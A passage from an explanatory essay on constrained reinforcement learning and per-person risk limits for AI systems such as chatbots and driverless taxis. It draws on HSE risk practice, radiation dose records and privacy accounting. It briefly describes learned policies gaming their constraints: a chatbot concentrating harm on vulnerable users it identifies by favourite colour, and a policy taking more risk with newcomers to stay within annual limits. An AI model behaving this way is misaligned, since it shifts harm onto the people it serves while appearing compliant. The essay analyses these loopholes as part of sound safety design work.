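They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with seven weightings and compared it with Safe RLHF, which limits only the average. Their cost model rated 93 per cent of responses safe with Safe RLHF and between 88 and 97 per cent with the new versions, with the CVaR version scoring highest. The CVaR version's most harmful responses were less harmful than those of Safe RLHF, although its average cost was higher. On adversarial prompts from outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful in 29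 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 25 per cent, a gap within the variation between training runs.

These constraints are sensitive to the severity of harm. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations. It could cause a harm of size 1 in each of 10,000 conversations, or a harm of size 10 in each of 1,000. The average harm per conversation is 0.01 either way. But the CVaR of the worst 0.1 per cent is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a tail constraint can reject the second.

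But the 1,000 severe conversations could involve 1,000 people once each or 10 people a hundred times each. Every constraint of this kind gives both cases the same score, because the sorted list of harms is the same. Chittepu and colleagues call the measures "law-invariant", meaning they depend only on the distribution of outcomes. For deaths, which don't vary in severity, tail constraints on pooled outcomes give even the million-person cases the same score, for the reason proved earlier.

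Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculate the tail separately for each prompt. They average the scores of the worst fraction of possible responses to each prompt, then average the results over all prompts. This guards against the model producing an unusually bad response by chance. But because the last step averages over prompts, good results on some can still make up for bad results on others.

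With yes-or-no harms, this order of averaging can favour concentrating risk on a few people. Suppose each of a million people is treated as a prompt, and CVaR is calculated over the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes for each. If everybody bears a risk of 1 in a million, each person's CVaR is 0.01, and so is the average. If 1,000 people bear a risk of 1 in 1,000 and everyone else bears none, CVaR is 1, the maximum, for those 1,000 people and zero for the rest, so the average is 0.001. The concentrated policy therefore looks ten times safer. To reverse this ranking, the designer would have to apply CVaR *across* people to each person's conditional risk.

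### Different limits for different people

The limit can differ from person to person. HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, and a designer can vary the limit in a similar way by replacing d with d(z). The training loop hardly changes, except that step 4 now compares the predicted cost with each person's own limit. How people are classified then matters, because a service could relax a person's limit by recording them as a worker.

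Users can also set their own level of caution. The model that Liu and colleagues trained accepts a risk level with each prompt, and a lower level makes it focus on avoiding rarer and worse responses. In their tests, this single model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level. However, the setting doesn't limit the user's risk, and people who never use the system, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, can't choose the level.

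Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, propose a way to derive one limit from many users. They study how to learn shared safety rules from people with different goals by asking each person which of two behaviours they prefer. Their main method covers actions that everyone considers unsafe. In an extension, users agree on what counts as a cost but tolerate different total costs, and the consensus limit is the threshold of the most permissive user.

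Suppose three users tolerate risks of up to 1, 2 and 10. A consensus limit rules out only what all of them would reject, so it is 10, and a policy could impose ten times the risk the first user accepts. One unusually tolerant person could raise the limit for a million others. Choosing the lowest threshold would protect everyone, but the most cautious user would then decide for all. Separate limits avoid both problems when the system serves one person at a time. An action that affects several people has to satisfy all of their limits.

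Lin and Brown also show how combining safe behaviours can exceed a limit on total cost. Their system solves new tasks by switching between learned skills. Suppose one skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and another incurs a cost of 1 at the second. Each stays within a limit of 1, but a system that switches from the first skill to the second after the first step incurs a total of 2. Keeping the same skill for the whole episode prevents this but makes the system less flexible. The extension is untested, and the preferences in their experiments came from formulas instead of real people.

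### The forms compared

In this table, the million-person case is the one with 1,000 people at a risk of 1 in 1,000. The individual limit is 1 in 10,000 unless the table lists a different one.

| Constraint | What it guarantees | Does it catch the million-person case? | Data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average budget | Average risk is at most d | No | Pooled outcomes | Low risks offset high ones |
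| Limit for every person | Nobody's risk exceeds d, given what the system knows about them | Yes, if the system can recognise the 1,000 | Traits that predict risk, and an estimate of risk for each combination | Missing traits hide high risks, and some cases have no safe policy |
| Chance constraint across people | At most a share α of people are over the limit | Only if α is below 0.1% | The same estimates, though an auditor can check a sample | The exceptions can be the same people every time, at any level of risk |
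| Tail constraint on pooled cost (CVaR or dominance) | The worst outcomes are not too severe | No | The severity of each outcome | It ignores who suffers the outcomes |
| Tail within each prompt, averaged over prompts | A limit on the typical prompt's worst responses | No, and it can favour concentration | Several responses to each prompt | Good prompts offset bad ones |
| Limit that varies by person | Nobody's risk exceeds the limit for their class | Yes, if the limit for the 1,000 is below 1 in 1,000 | Risk estimates, plus each person's class or tolerance | A wrong class or a permissive threshold weakens protection |

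## Whose risk should be measured when no individual's risk can be estimated?

A limit for each person requires an estimate of each person's risk, and nobody's own record is long enough to provide one. If somebody's yearly risk of death is p, their chance of surviving n years of exposure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below the public limit of 1 in 10,000, an assessor needs a death-free record so long that a risk at the limit would have produced it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

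(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 29,956

That is about 30,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person exposed for one year. Surviving 80 years beside a hazard would show only that a person's own risk was below about 1 in 27 a year.

An assessor could collect 30,000 person-years by following 30,000 people for a year, but the result would apply only to their average risk. Suppose 300 of them face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the rest face none. The chance that nobody dies that year is 74 per cent, so the group would probably pass the test even though 300 of its members face ten times the limit. The assessor therefore has to decide which people are similar enough to count together.

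### A hypothetical person for each exposed population

HSE usually assesses risk for a hypothetical person assumed to be in some fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it, someone who lives at a fixed point, or someone with an assumed pattern of life. For chemicals that do harm after long exposure, the hypothetical person is often a healthy worker who works exactly 40 hours a week.

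HSE has legal and practical reasons for not assessing each real person. The courts have interpreted "risk" in the main British safety law as the possibility of danger, so HSE can act before anyone is exposed. Assessing everyone would also take a lot of work, because people differ in age, physique, abilities and circumstances, and it would be hard to draw useful conclusions from so many separate assessments.

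A hazard usually needs several hypothetical people, with at least one for each exposed population. To assess the radiation risk to people outside a nuclear site, assessors use three, for example:

- **Direct radiation in normal operation:** a child who is always in the dwelling nearest the site.
- **Routine discharges:** someone who regularly eats the greatest plausible quantity of the local food that the discharges affect most.
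- **Accidents:** someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout a release, in the weather that causes the greatest exposure.

These lifestyles produce the highest doses the assessors think realistic, so the calculations should not understate the risk. Real people can compare their circumstances with the hypothetical person's to judge whether they face more or less risk. HSE also expects assessors to check whether the people actually exposed fit the profile, since those who don't may need stricter protection. And an employer can't use the method to claim that it keeps exposure low by replacing the people exposed.

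Using a hypothetical person also makes risk easier to estimate. Once an assessor has fixed the pattern of exposure, the yearly risk is roughly the number of exposures times the risk per exposure, and data from many people can help to estimate both. A developer can also run a learned policy in simulation with the same hypothetical person as many times as necessary. If that person encounters the system 100 times a year, the public limit allows a risk of 1 in a million per encounter. About 3 million simulated encounters without a death would show with 95 per cent confidence that the policy meets this limit in the simulation. The result would apply to real people only if the simulated person behaved as they do.

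For a chatbot, one hypothetical person might be a teenager who talks to it about suicide for three hours every night. The developer would need to compare such profiles with how people use the service, and add a profile if some users matched none of them.

### The representative person

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends limits on radiation exposure, uses a similar concept, the representative person. ICRPaedia's *Representative person* (2019) defines this as someone whose dose is typical of the most exposed people in a group, excluding those with extreme habits.

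ICRP (2004), a task group's proposal, described two ways to calculate the dose to the representative person. A probabilistic calculation uses the whole range of possible contamination levels and habits. A simpler, deterministic calculation uses a single best estimate of contamination and sets habits at either the average for the most exposed group or the 95th percentile of national or regional data. At the 95th percentile, about one person in 20 would, for example, eat more of the contaminated food than the representative person.

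Setting several habits at the 95th percentile can describe almost nobody. If two habits are unrelated, only one person in 400 exceeds the 95th percentile for both. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency's *Principles for the assessment of prospective public doses* deals with this by starting from realistic combinations of habits. Assessors draw up several candidates for the representative person, estimate each one's dose and then choose among them.

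Leaving out extreme habits makes sense when dose rises gradually with a habit such as eating local fish, because people slightly above the 95th percentile get only slightly more than the representative person. Under a learned policy, risk can rise much more abruptly from one person to the next. In the earlier example, the 1,000 people who bear all the risk are only 0.1 per cent of the million, so the person at the 95th percentile of risk bears none. A regulator who applied the 95th-percentile rule to risk itself would conclude that the system was safe. An assessor could find the problem by using a hypothetical person based on the most exposed people, but only if the assessor knew what set those people apart.

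### Bystanders and fixed locations

A driverless-taxi company knows who its passengers are, but it has no account for a pedestrian who walks past its cars, so it can't add up that pedestrian's risk over a year without tracking them. It can instead calculate the risk at a fixed location for a hypothetical person who is always there or who uses the place in an assumed way. HSE gives the examples of the child in the nearest home and the person at the point of highest dose.

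Suppose a hypothetical pedestrian crosses the road at the same junction 500 times a year and encounters one of the company's cars on a fifth of those crossings. At a risk of 1 in a million per encounter, the pedestrian's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is exactly the public limit. If poor visibility at the junction tripled that risk to 3 in 10,000, the company would have to slow its cars down or send fewer of them that way. The company needs counts of cars and crossings for this calculation, but it doesn't need to identify any pedestrians.

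Risk at a location can differ from the risk to the people who go there. Someone whose route to work includes three dangerous junctions bears the risk from all three. A wheelchair user may face more risk than other pedestrians at the same junction. A company would therefore need to define its hypothetical people by route and vulnerability as well as by place.

### A cost limit for each named group

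To use these ideas in training, a designer can name the groups that need protection and give each one its own limit. If C(z) is again the expected cost of an episode given what the system knows about the person and their situation, the constraints are:

average of C(z) over the people in group g ≤ d_g, for each of the G groups

For a taxi fleet, the groups might be passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and the company's workers, with a higher risk limit for the workers. Training needs only one multiplier per group, which is much simpler than the network of multipliers needed to limit each person's risk. It can also pool data from the members of each group.

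But a cap on a group's average has the same weakness as an average budget, because a few members could bear most of the group's risk. The designer would follow HSE's approach more closely by applying d_g to a hypothetical person near the top of the group's range of risk instead of to the group's average. Dividing the group into smaller ones would also help, but each would have less data.

### Capping risk and equalising it

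Much of the research on group fairness in reinforcement learning limits the difference between groups but not how badly any group may fare. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) requires the expected rewards of every pair of groups to differ by at most ε in every task. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) requires equality at each step of an episode. In one version, a lender must approve the same proportion of applicants from each group, and in another, the same proportion of *qualified* applicants, so a lender that approved nobody would satisfy both.

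A system can satisfy rules of this kind by making the better-off group worse off. Suppose group B, with 10,000 people, faces an annual risk of death of at least 5 in 100,000 under any policy, perhaps because its members are frail. Group A, with 990,000 people, faces 1 in 100,000. If the groups' risks may differ by at most 1 in 100,000, the policy has to raise A's risk to 4 in 100,000. About 30 more people in A would die each year, and nobody in B would be any safer. A cap of 10 in 100,000 would require no change, since both groups are already below it.

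Limits on differences can also be too weak, because they allow both groups to face a risk of 1 in 100. However, they catch large inequalities below the cap, which caps miss. If pedestrians face a risk of 9 in 100,000 and passengers 1 in a million, both groups are within the public limit, but somebody should ask why the pedestrians' risk is 90 times higher.

An alternative is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, an approach known as minimax. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* that no group does worse under minimax than under any policy that equalises rewards. If an equal policy gives every group a reward of v, the minimax policy gives its worst-off group at least v, so every group gets at least v. The same argument holds for risk when the policy minimises the highest group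 risk. A cap is less demanding than minimax because it has no further effect once every group is below the limit.

Song and colleagues also studied how to meet a group constraint during training, when estimates are still uncertain. Their algorithm calculates the largest plausible difference between two groups by subtracting a low estimate of one group's reward from a high estimate of the other's. It uses only policies that keep this difference within ε. They prove that, with high probability, the constraint holds in every training episode if training starts with a policy known to satisfy it. A designer could adapt this method to cap each group's risk by requiring a high estimate of that risk to stay below the group's limit. Estimates for a small group would be very uncertain, so few policies would qualify at first.

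The algorithm was tested on a simulated river with seven positions, where two groups moved according to different probabilities. One task was to reach the far end and the other was to pass the third position. An older method that controlled the difference between groups only in the first task violated the constraint significantly in the second, even though both tasks involved swimming the same way. The new algorithm did not violate the constraint significantly in either task. By the same logic, a cap on a group's risk of death doesn't guarantee a limit on its risk of injury, which would need its own cap.

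### Harm that appears only in combinations

Limits on named groups can miss people who belong to several of them. Suppose a million people differ in ten yes-or-no traits, such as being over 65 or living alone, each independent of the others and present in half the population. The traits divide the population into 1,024 combinations of about 977 people each. If everyone with one combination faces a risk of 1 in 1,000 and everyone else faces none, no group defined by a single trait has an average risk above about 2 in a million. Even groups defined by six traits are all below the public limit, so an auditor would have to check combinations of seven or more traits to find the problem.

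The number of combinations doubles with each extra trait, so 20 traits give more than a million. Listing a separate constraint for each combination becomes impractical. Eaton and colleagues avoid the list by treating training as a game between two parts of an algorithm, a "learner" that chooses policies and a "regulator" that searches for groups the policies serve badly.

In their model, each state of the environment can belong to many overlapping groups, and a reward earned in that state counts towards all of them. The aim is to earn the most total reward while every group receives at least a minimum amount, α. The version that they tested, FairFictRL, repeats three steps:

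1. The regulator evaluates the mixture of all policies so far and finds the group furthest below the minimum. It gives that group a fixed weight, or gives no weight if every group has reached the minimum.
2. The learner averages the weights from all earlier rounds and increases the reward in states that belong to the weighted groups. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds the best policy for these adjusted rewards.
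3. The algorithm adds the new policy to the mixture.

The regulator needs only a way to search for the worst-off group, not a separate record for each group. For groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no traits, Eaton and colleagues prove that a more complicated version reaches an approximate solution in a number of rounds that depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. FairFictRL is simpler, but its proof guarantees success only as the number of rounds grows without limit. Both versions assume that the search for the worst-off group and the ordinary learning step can run efficiently.

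In a test of FairFictRL, an agent moved between connected points in a small simulated network. The points formed three groups by number of connections and gave rewards of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per step, with the highest reward at the best-connected points. Without a constraint, the best policy was to go to a well-connected point and stay there, so the other two groups received almost nothing. When each group was required to receive at least 0.04 per step, all three reached that minimum after a few rounds and stayed above it.

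With this protection, the agent's total reward can be no more than 0.20 per step, compared with 0.3 without it. To get 0.04 for each of the two poorer groups, the agent has to spend at least 40 per cent of its time at points that give a reward of 0.1 and 20 per cent at points that give 0.2. When the researchers raised the minimum further, the total kept falling until all groups received the same amount.

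The experiment shows that the game can work, but its three non-overlapping groups are a poor test of a method designed for very large numbers of overlapping ones. The minimum also applies to a group's total reward, not to the average per member, so it is the same for a group of ten people as for a group of a million. To limit risk instead, a designer could cap each group's expected deaths at the individual limit multiplied by its number of members. This should be possible because the theory allows a different threshold for each group.

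The algorithm outputs a mixture of policies, and the guarantee covers the average over the mixture. Any single policy might treat some group very badly while other policies compensate. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only the positive part of each violation, the same remedy that stopped safe chatbot responses from offsetting unsafe ones.

An efficient search also can't make up for missing data. To show that all 1,024 combinations in the example were below 1 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence in the results as a whole, an assessor would need about 99,000 death-free person-years for each combination. The total is about 100 million person-years, or a century of records on a million people. For harms as rare as death, risk estimates for small groups have to come partly from models, tests and less serious incidents.

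### Groups that nobody has named

Naming groups protects people only if somebody has thought of the right traits and combinations. Duchi and colleagues instead use the CVaR of conditional risk, which is the highest average risk in any group above a chosen size. If α is now the smallest share of the population that a group must contain to be protected, then:

CVaR = the minimum over η of [η + (1/α) × average of max(C(z) − η, 0)]

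Here η is a threshold. The formula averages the part of each person's risk above η over the whole population, divides by α and adds η back. The minimum occurs when η is the risk at the edge of the worst-off share α of the population. This minimum equals the average conditional risk of the people in that share.

In the million-person example, the choice of α determines whether the system passes:

| Smallest protected share | People in it | Average risk of the worst-off group that size | Public limit of 1 in 10,000 |
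|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | met |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | met |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | just met |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | exceeded tenfold |

When α is 1 per cent, the average includes the 1,000 people at risk and 9,000 who face none, so it falls to exactly the limit. At 0.1 per cent, it includes only the 1,000 people at risk. By lowering α, a designer can therefore move gradually from an average budget, where α is 100 per cent, to a limit for every person, where α is one person's share of the population. Limiting the CVaR at 0.1 per cent would cap the average risk of every group of at least 1,000 people, including every overlapping combination of that size, as long as z includes the traits that define the group.

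C(z) is hard to estimate when each person is unique and the data contain only one outcome per person. Duchi and colleagues assume that people with similar traits have similar risks. Their method allows harm recorded for one person to be reassigned to others, with a penalty that grows with how different those people are. If one person had a bad outcome but similar people did well, the method spreads most of that harm among them, because it was probably bad luck. A cluster of bad outcomes remains, because similar people did badly too. The method reduces to the ordinary average when there is no penalty, and to CVaR of pooled outcomes when the penalty is prohibitively high, in which case it can't distinguish unlucky people from people at high risk.

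Duchi and colleagues tested the method on prediction models, which don't act on the world as a policy does. One test used American records to predict whether people convicted of a crime would offend again. For each of seven traits, the researchers measured the error rates for people with and without the trait and recorded the higher one. With ordinary training, this rate was between 37.5 and 44.6 per cent. One setting of the new method lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points for six traits and barely changed it for the seventh, being young. Two versions of CVaR on pooled outcomes raised it for every trait, by between 1.2 and 10.9 points. The new method's gains were modest, but the researchers didn't have to specify which groups to protect.

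In another test, 13 people had rated how similar each pair of words was, so the models could be compared with more reliable answers. All the models were accurate on average, but on the hardest 5 per cent or so of word pairs, the ordinary model did little better than guessing. The pooled method nearly halved that error, and the new method reduced it further.

The method's main guarantee requires a lot of data when people have many traits. With ten traits, halving the error can take about 2,000 times as many people. The method did much better than this in simulations, where it beat both alternatives with 50 traits and a few thousand examples. Protecting smaller groups is also harder. Even when researchers can observe each person repeatedly, the possible error grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the share of people in the worst-off group. Moving from the worst-off 1 per cent to the worst-off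 0.1 per cent therefore takes up to 100 times as many people and 100 times as many observations of each person to keep the same error.

Unrecorded traits are another limitation. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to cases where hidden factors can change anyone's conditional risk by at most δ, which the assessor has to supply. The true average risk for the worst-off group could then exceed the estimate by as much as δ. To certify a limit of 1 in 10,000, an assessor would have to be confident that nothing missing from the records raises anyone's risk by even that much. No assessor could be confident of that for a chatbot whose records don't show which users are suicidal.

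A learned policy may also break the assumption that similar people face similar risks. Risks from radiation or pollution usually change gradually from one person to the next, but a learned policy can treat two nearly identical people very differently, as the chatbot did when it learned to identify vulnerable simulated users by their favourite colour. If the method treats a difference in favourite colour as trivial, it will average the harm to the targeted users with the outcomes of users who were never in danger, and its estimate of the targeted group's risk will be too low.

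## How can an annual limit govern a system that acts one episode at a time?

The system has to add up each person's risk from one episode to the next and become more cautious with anyone who is approaching the annual limit. A risk budget per episode can't do this, because it doesn't depend on how many episodes a person has.

### From one episode to a year

If somebody has n episodes a year, each with an independent risk of death p, their chance of surviving them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

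annual risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about n × p when that is small

At a risk of 1 in 10 million per episode, a person with 50 episodes a year faces an annual risk of 5 in a million. A person with 2,000 episodes a year faces an annual risk of 2 in 10,000, which is twice HSE's limit for the public, even though each episode meets the same budget.

Multiplying n by p never understates the annual risk. Wachi and colleagues give a more general form of this rule, in which the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one. The sum of the risks is therefore an upper bound even if episodes differ or affect one another. For the person with 2,000 episodes, the sum is too high by only 0.01 per cent. The error is large only when the annual risk is large. A thousand episodes at 1 in 1,000 each add up to 100 per cent, but the true annual risk is 63 per cent.

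### Averages over episodes and over people

Suppose 990,000 people have 50 episodes a year each, and another 10,000 people have 2,000 each. The heavy users are 1 per cent of the population but account for 29 per cent of the 69.5 million episodes and two of the seven expected deaths. The average risk is 1 in 10 million per episode, or about 7 in a million per person per year. Neither average shows that the 10,000 heavy users are over the public limit.

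The two averages also respond differently to changes in use. If everyone used the system twice as much, the average per episode would stay the same while each person's annual risk doubled. An operator could halve the average per episode by adding 69.5 million harmless episodes, without making anyone safer. Counting each long trip or conversation as two episodes would have the same effect.

Bringing the heavy users within the limit need not increase expected deaths. The policy could halve their risk to 1 in 20 million per episode and raise everyone else's to about 1.2 in 10 million. Heavy users' annual risk would then be exactly 1 in 10,000, and everyone else's would rise from 5 to 6 in a million. Expected deaths and the average risk per episode would not change, so an average budget alone gives no reason to prefer this arrangement.

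If the designer instead capped every episode at 1 in 20 million, someone with 5,000 episodes a year would still be over the annual limit, while someone with 50 would be held to a fortieth of it and might lose much of the system's benefit. A better rule would depend on how much risk each person has already borne.

### Putting the remaining allowance in the policy's view

An exposure account is a running total of the risk a system has imposed on one person in the current period. The person starts the year with a risk allowance, such as 1 in 10,000, and the system deducts an amount for each action that puts them at risk. The policy has access to the remaining allowance, so it can treat two otherwise identical people differently if one has used more of theirs.

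Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, developed a method of this kind for a single episode. They add the remaining safety budget, z, to the information on which the policy bases its actions. In the simplest version, z starts at the full budget d, and each step reduces it:

new z = old z − cost of the action just taken

The policy receives its usual reward while z is zero or more, and a large penalty at every step once z falls below zero. In theory the penalty is infinite, so any policy that avoids it stays within the budget in every possible run, not just on average. The method changes only the training environment, so designers can combine it with most existing learning algorithms.

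One experiment shows why this matters for the distribution of risk. The task was to balance a double pendulum (two rods joined by a hinge), and the researchers designed it so that safety conflicted with performance. Methods with an average constraint learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the constraint, but their costs varied widely between runs. If each starting position were a person, some people would have borne more of the risk than others. The new method gave the best overall performance on this task.

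When the researchers hid the remaining budget from the policy, it became overcautious, leaving much of the budget unused and performing far worse. They also trained a policy with starting budgets chosen at random between 5 and 100, and it worked well in tests at 40 and 80. Handling different starting budgets is useful for an exposure account because people will begin each episode with different amounts left.

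The guarantee was weaker in practice than in theory. In a harder task, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area, a few test runs went over budget. In a few others, the policy prioritized safety and performed badly. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training, so a designer would have to train the policy in simulation. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the approach to problems that have no final step.

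### Charging for deaths before they happen

To apply this method to an annual limit, the designer has to carry the remaining allowance over from one episode to the next and change what counts against it. If the system deducted 1 for a death and 0 for survival, a person could survive 2,000 dangerous episodes and still have a full allowance. The system would deduct nothing until the person died, which is too late to protect them. And a limit on deaths that must hold in every possible run would again rule out any risk at all.

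The system therefore has to charge each action's *predicted* risk, whether or not anyone comes to harm. Let ρₜ be the person's risk of death from action t, given everything that has happened so far. If the policy always keeps the total within the limit L, then:

chance of death in the year = average of (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) over all possible years ≤ L

The equality holds because a person can die only once, so the chance of death equals the expected number of deaths. Each action adds its own risk to that number. If these risks sum to at most L in every possible year, their average sum is also at most L. The result still holds if the policy chooses later actions in response to earlier events.

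The system also has to leave enough of the annual allowance for later episodes. Suppose the allowance is 1 in 10,000, and that bold treatment carries a risk of 1 in 10 million per episode and cautious treatment 1 in 100 million. If the system treats a person with 2,000 episodes a year boldly from January, it will use up the allowance after 1,000 episodes. Treating the other 1,000 cautiously would still bring the total to 1.1 in 10,000. To stay within the limit, the system can treat at most 888 of the 2,000 episodes boldly. Someone with 50 episodes could have bold treatment every time and use only 5 per cent of the allowance.

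A policy can learn this kind of pacing only if training covers a whole year of a person's use. Otherwise, it will draw on the allowance whenever that increases the reward in the current episode. An allowance that resets every January would also let the system impose a year's risk in December and another year's in January. Applying the limit to any 12-month period would prevent this.

### Dose records and privacy accounts

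Radiation protection has kept accounts of this kind for workers. *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* require British employers to limit each worker's annual radiation dose, and *Dose limits*, a schedule to the regulations, sets the limit for adult employees at 20 millisieverts in a calendar year. If an employer can show that this limit is impracticable for a person's work, the regulations instead allow 100 millisieverts over any five consecutive calendar years, with no more than 50 in any one year. A worker who received 50 millisieverts in each of two successive years could not receive any more for the next three.

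The dose limit is in effect a limit on predicted risk, because doses are recorded without waiting to see whether they cause cancer. According to guidance from the University of Glasgow, a worker who received 20 millisieverts every year would not exceed an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 until retirement age. The predicted risk would average 1 in 1,300 a year over the whole working life.

A worker's dose record also moves with them between workplaces. HSE's *Radiation Passbook* explains that employees must have a passbook before they start work in an area that another employer controls. The passbook records an estimated dose for each period of work, normally before the worker leaves the site, and states the worker's dose limits and cumulative dose for the year. If somebody has several employers, the employers must all share dose information so that the total stays within the annual limit,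 according to the British Institute of Radiology's *Keeping individual dose ALARP*.

Differential privacy, developed by data privacy researchers, is a closer mathematical parallel. It limits how much the results of an analysis can depend on any one person's data, usually by adding random noise. Each further analysis can reveal a little more, so the privacy losses add up. The usual method counts the worst-case loss for every person, and all use of the data has to stop once the worst-case total reaches the budget.

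Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, keep a running total for each person of how much the analyses could reveal about them. Before each analysis, the algorithm calculates how much it would add to each person's total and leaves out anyone whose total would exceed the budget. When an analysis sums one number per person and adds noise, the amount added to a person's total is proportional to the square of their number. Someone whose number is half the maximum therefore uses a quarter as much of the budget each time as someone at the maximum, and can be included in four times as many analyses.

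Feldman and Zrnic proved that the total charge stays within the budget even though each charge depends on the results of earlier analyses. An exposure account needs the same property because a policy chooses its actions based on what has already happened.

| | Radiation dose record | Privacy account | Exposure account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is charged | Radiation dose | The most an analysis could reveal about the person | Predicted risk of death |
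| When | After a period of work | Before each analysis | Before each action |
| When the allowance runs out | The employer must prevent further exposure | The analysis leaves out the person's data | Only the lowest-risk actions remain |

A person who reaches their limit loses a service if a taxi or medical system turns them away, but may not notice if an analyst leaves out their data. Leaving people out also affects the analysis, because Feldman and Zrnic guarantee accurate results only for those still included.

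### Several systems and several accounts

If ten companies each allow a person a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, that person could bear 1 in 1,000 in total without any company exceeding its own limit. A regulator could give each company a tenth of the allowance, which would keep the total within 1 in 10,000 without the companies having to share records. But someone who used only one of the companies would then be limited to a tenth of their allowance.

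A single shared account avoids that waste but creates a new problem, as web developers found while designing a private way to measure advertising. *Cookie Monster* (2024) proposed that each person's device keep a separate privacy account for every advertiser. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that these separate limits can fail even if the advertisers don't collude. The advertisements a person sees may depend on what other advertisers have already learned, so one advertiser's results can carry information from the others. *Big Bird* recommended limiting the total privacy loss across all advertisers.

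But anybody can then use up the shared allowance. A malicious website could send a visitor through a series of web addresses that pose as separate advertisers. In an example from Tholoniat and colleagues, each advertiser may use 0.5 units of a total of 4, so eight addresses could use up the whole allowance in one visit. Their defence limits how much of the allowance each site can use and how many new sites can draw on it after a single action by the user. The draft web standard, which was under wide review in August 2026, has adopted this defence.

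An exposure account would need similar protection. One careless taxi company could use up a passenger's allowance by February, leaving nothing for safer competitors. Limits on each company's share would help, but the regulator would also have to verify the risk each company reports, since a company could make its share last longer by underreporting it.

Each account also has to correspond to one person. Someone with two accounts gets two allowances, while a family that shares one may lose access even though none of its members is near the limit. A radiation passbook avoids this by recording the worker's name and date of birth, but if a chatbot did the same, users would lose the privacy that leads some of them to confide in it.

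The balance itself can be sensitive. If a chatbot deducted more for conversations about suicide, a nearly empty account would reveal something about its owner. Feldman and Zrnic note that a person can see their own running total without learning anything private about others, and that each person's device could keep the account, as in *Cookie Monster*. Keeping accounts on devices would reduce central tracking but make duplicates harder to detect. For bystanders, who have no account, a company would still have to rely on hypothetical people.

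### The people who run out first

The people who use a system most and those it puts at most risk use up their allowance first. If a frail patient's risk per episode is four times the usual level, their allowance will last a quarter as long. Privacy accounts have the same effect. *S-BDT* (2023), which applies them to a machine-learning method, explains that only people with few others like them in the data incur the full privacy loss, so these people drop out first.

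Turning somebody away can leave them worse off, as with a single refused trip. Suppose somebody takes 2,000 taxi trips a year at a risk of 1 in 10 million each, and the company turns them away after 1,000. If they drive themselves for the other 1,000 at twice the risk per trip, their total annual risk is 3 in 10,000, compared with 2 in 10,000 if the company had kept serving them.

HSE says it would apply its framework flexibly where an activity has to enter the intolerable region for a short time, such as when emergency services are saving lives. An operator could likewise let a person exceed the allowance when the alternatives are more dangerous, and record the excess for a regulator to review. Without that review, operators could use the exception routinely to avoid the limit, since they can nearly always find a more dangerous alternative.

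### Errors in predicted risk

The account is only as reliable as the predictions that go into it. If the system predicts a third of the true risk, a person whose account shows a risk of 1 in 10,000 has borne 3 in 10,000. The policy can make such errors worse, because actions whose risk the system underestimates appear to use little of the person's annual limit, so the policy will choose them more often.

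Feldman and Zrnic point out that their method doesn't need exact charges, as long as each is at least as high as the true loss. An exposure account could use high estimates of risk in the same way. This protects people but reduces the service they get, since charging twice the true risk makes the allowance last half as long. Uncertainty is often greatest for unusual people, which is another reason they would run out of allowance first.

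HSE generally makes more cautious assumptions as uncertainty grows. When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, it assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. Recording an action's risk this way in an exposure account would use up the whole allowance at once, which amounts to forbidding the action.

An operator can check its predictions by adding up the charges in everyone's accounts and comparing the total with the number of people who died. In the example with heavy users, the total should be about seven deaths a year. If 20 people died, the predictions would almost certainly be too low. But a correct total wouldn't show that each person's charges were right, because the system could be overcharging some people and undercharging others.

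### Replacing the people exposed

Even if each person's risk is recorded perfectly, an annual limit can be met by spreading the same risk over more people. Suppose a job carries a 1 in 100 risk of death for someone who does it all year, ten times HSE's limit for workers. If ten people each did the job for about five weeks, each would bear a risk of 1 in 1,000, just within the limit, but the expected number of deaths would be the same.

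HSE warns that an employer could use this reasoning to avoid controls by periodically dismissing exposed workers and replacing them. It prevents this by assessing a hypothetical person with a period of exposure fixed in advance, so staff turnover doesn't affect the result. It also expects the controls that good practice requires to be in place however short the exposure. For example, a machine that needs a guard must have one even if somebody uses it for only a few minutes.

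A learned policy could find the same loophole without anyone intending it. When one person's allowance runs low, the policy can get more reward by taking more risk with a newcomer, whose allowance is full. Suppose a service has 10,000 users at a time, and each uses up an allowance of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death within a month and is then replaced by a new user. Over a year, 120,000 people would reach the limit without exceeding it, and about 12 of them would die. If the original 10,000 had stayed and the service had stopped when they reached the limit, the expected number of deaths would have been one.

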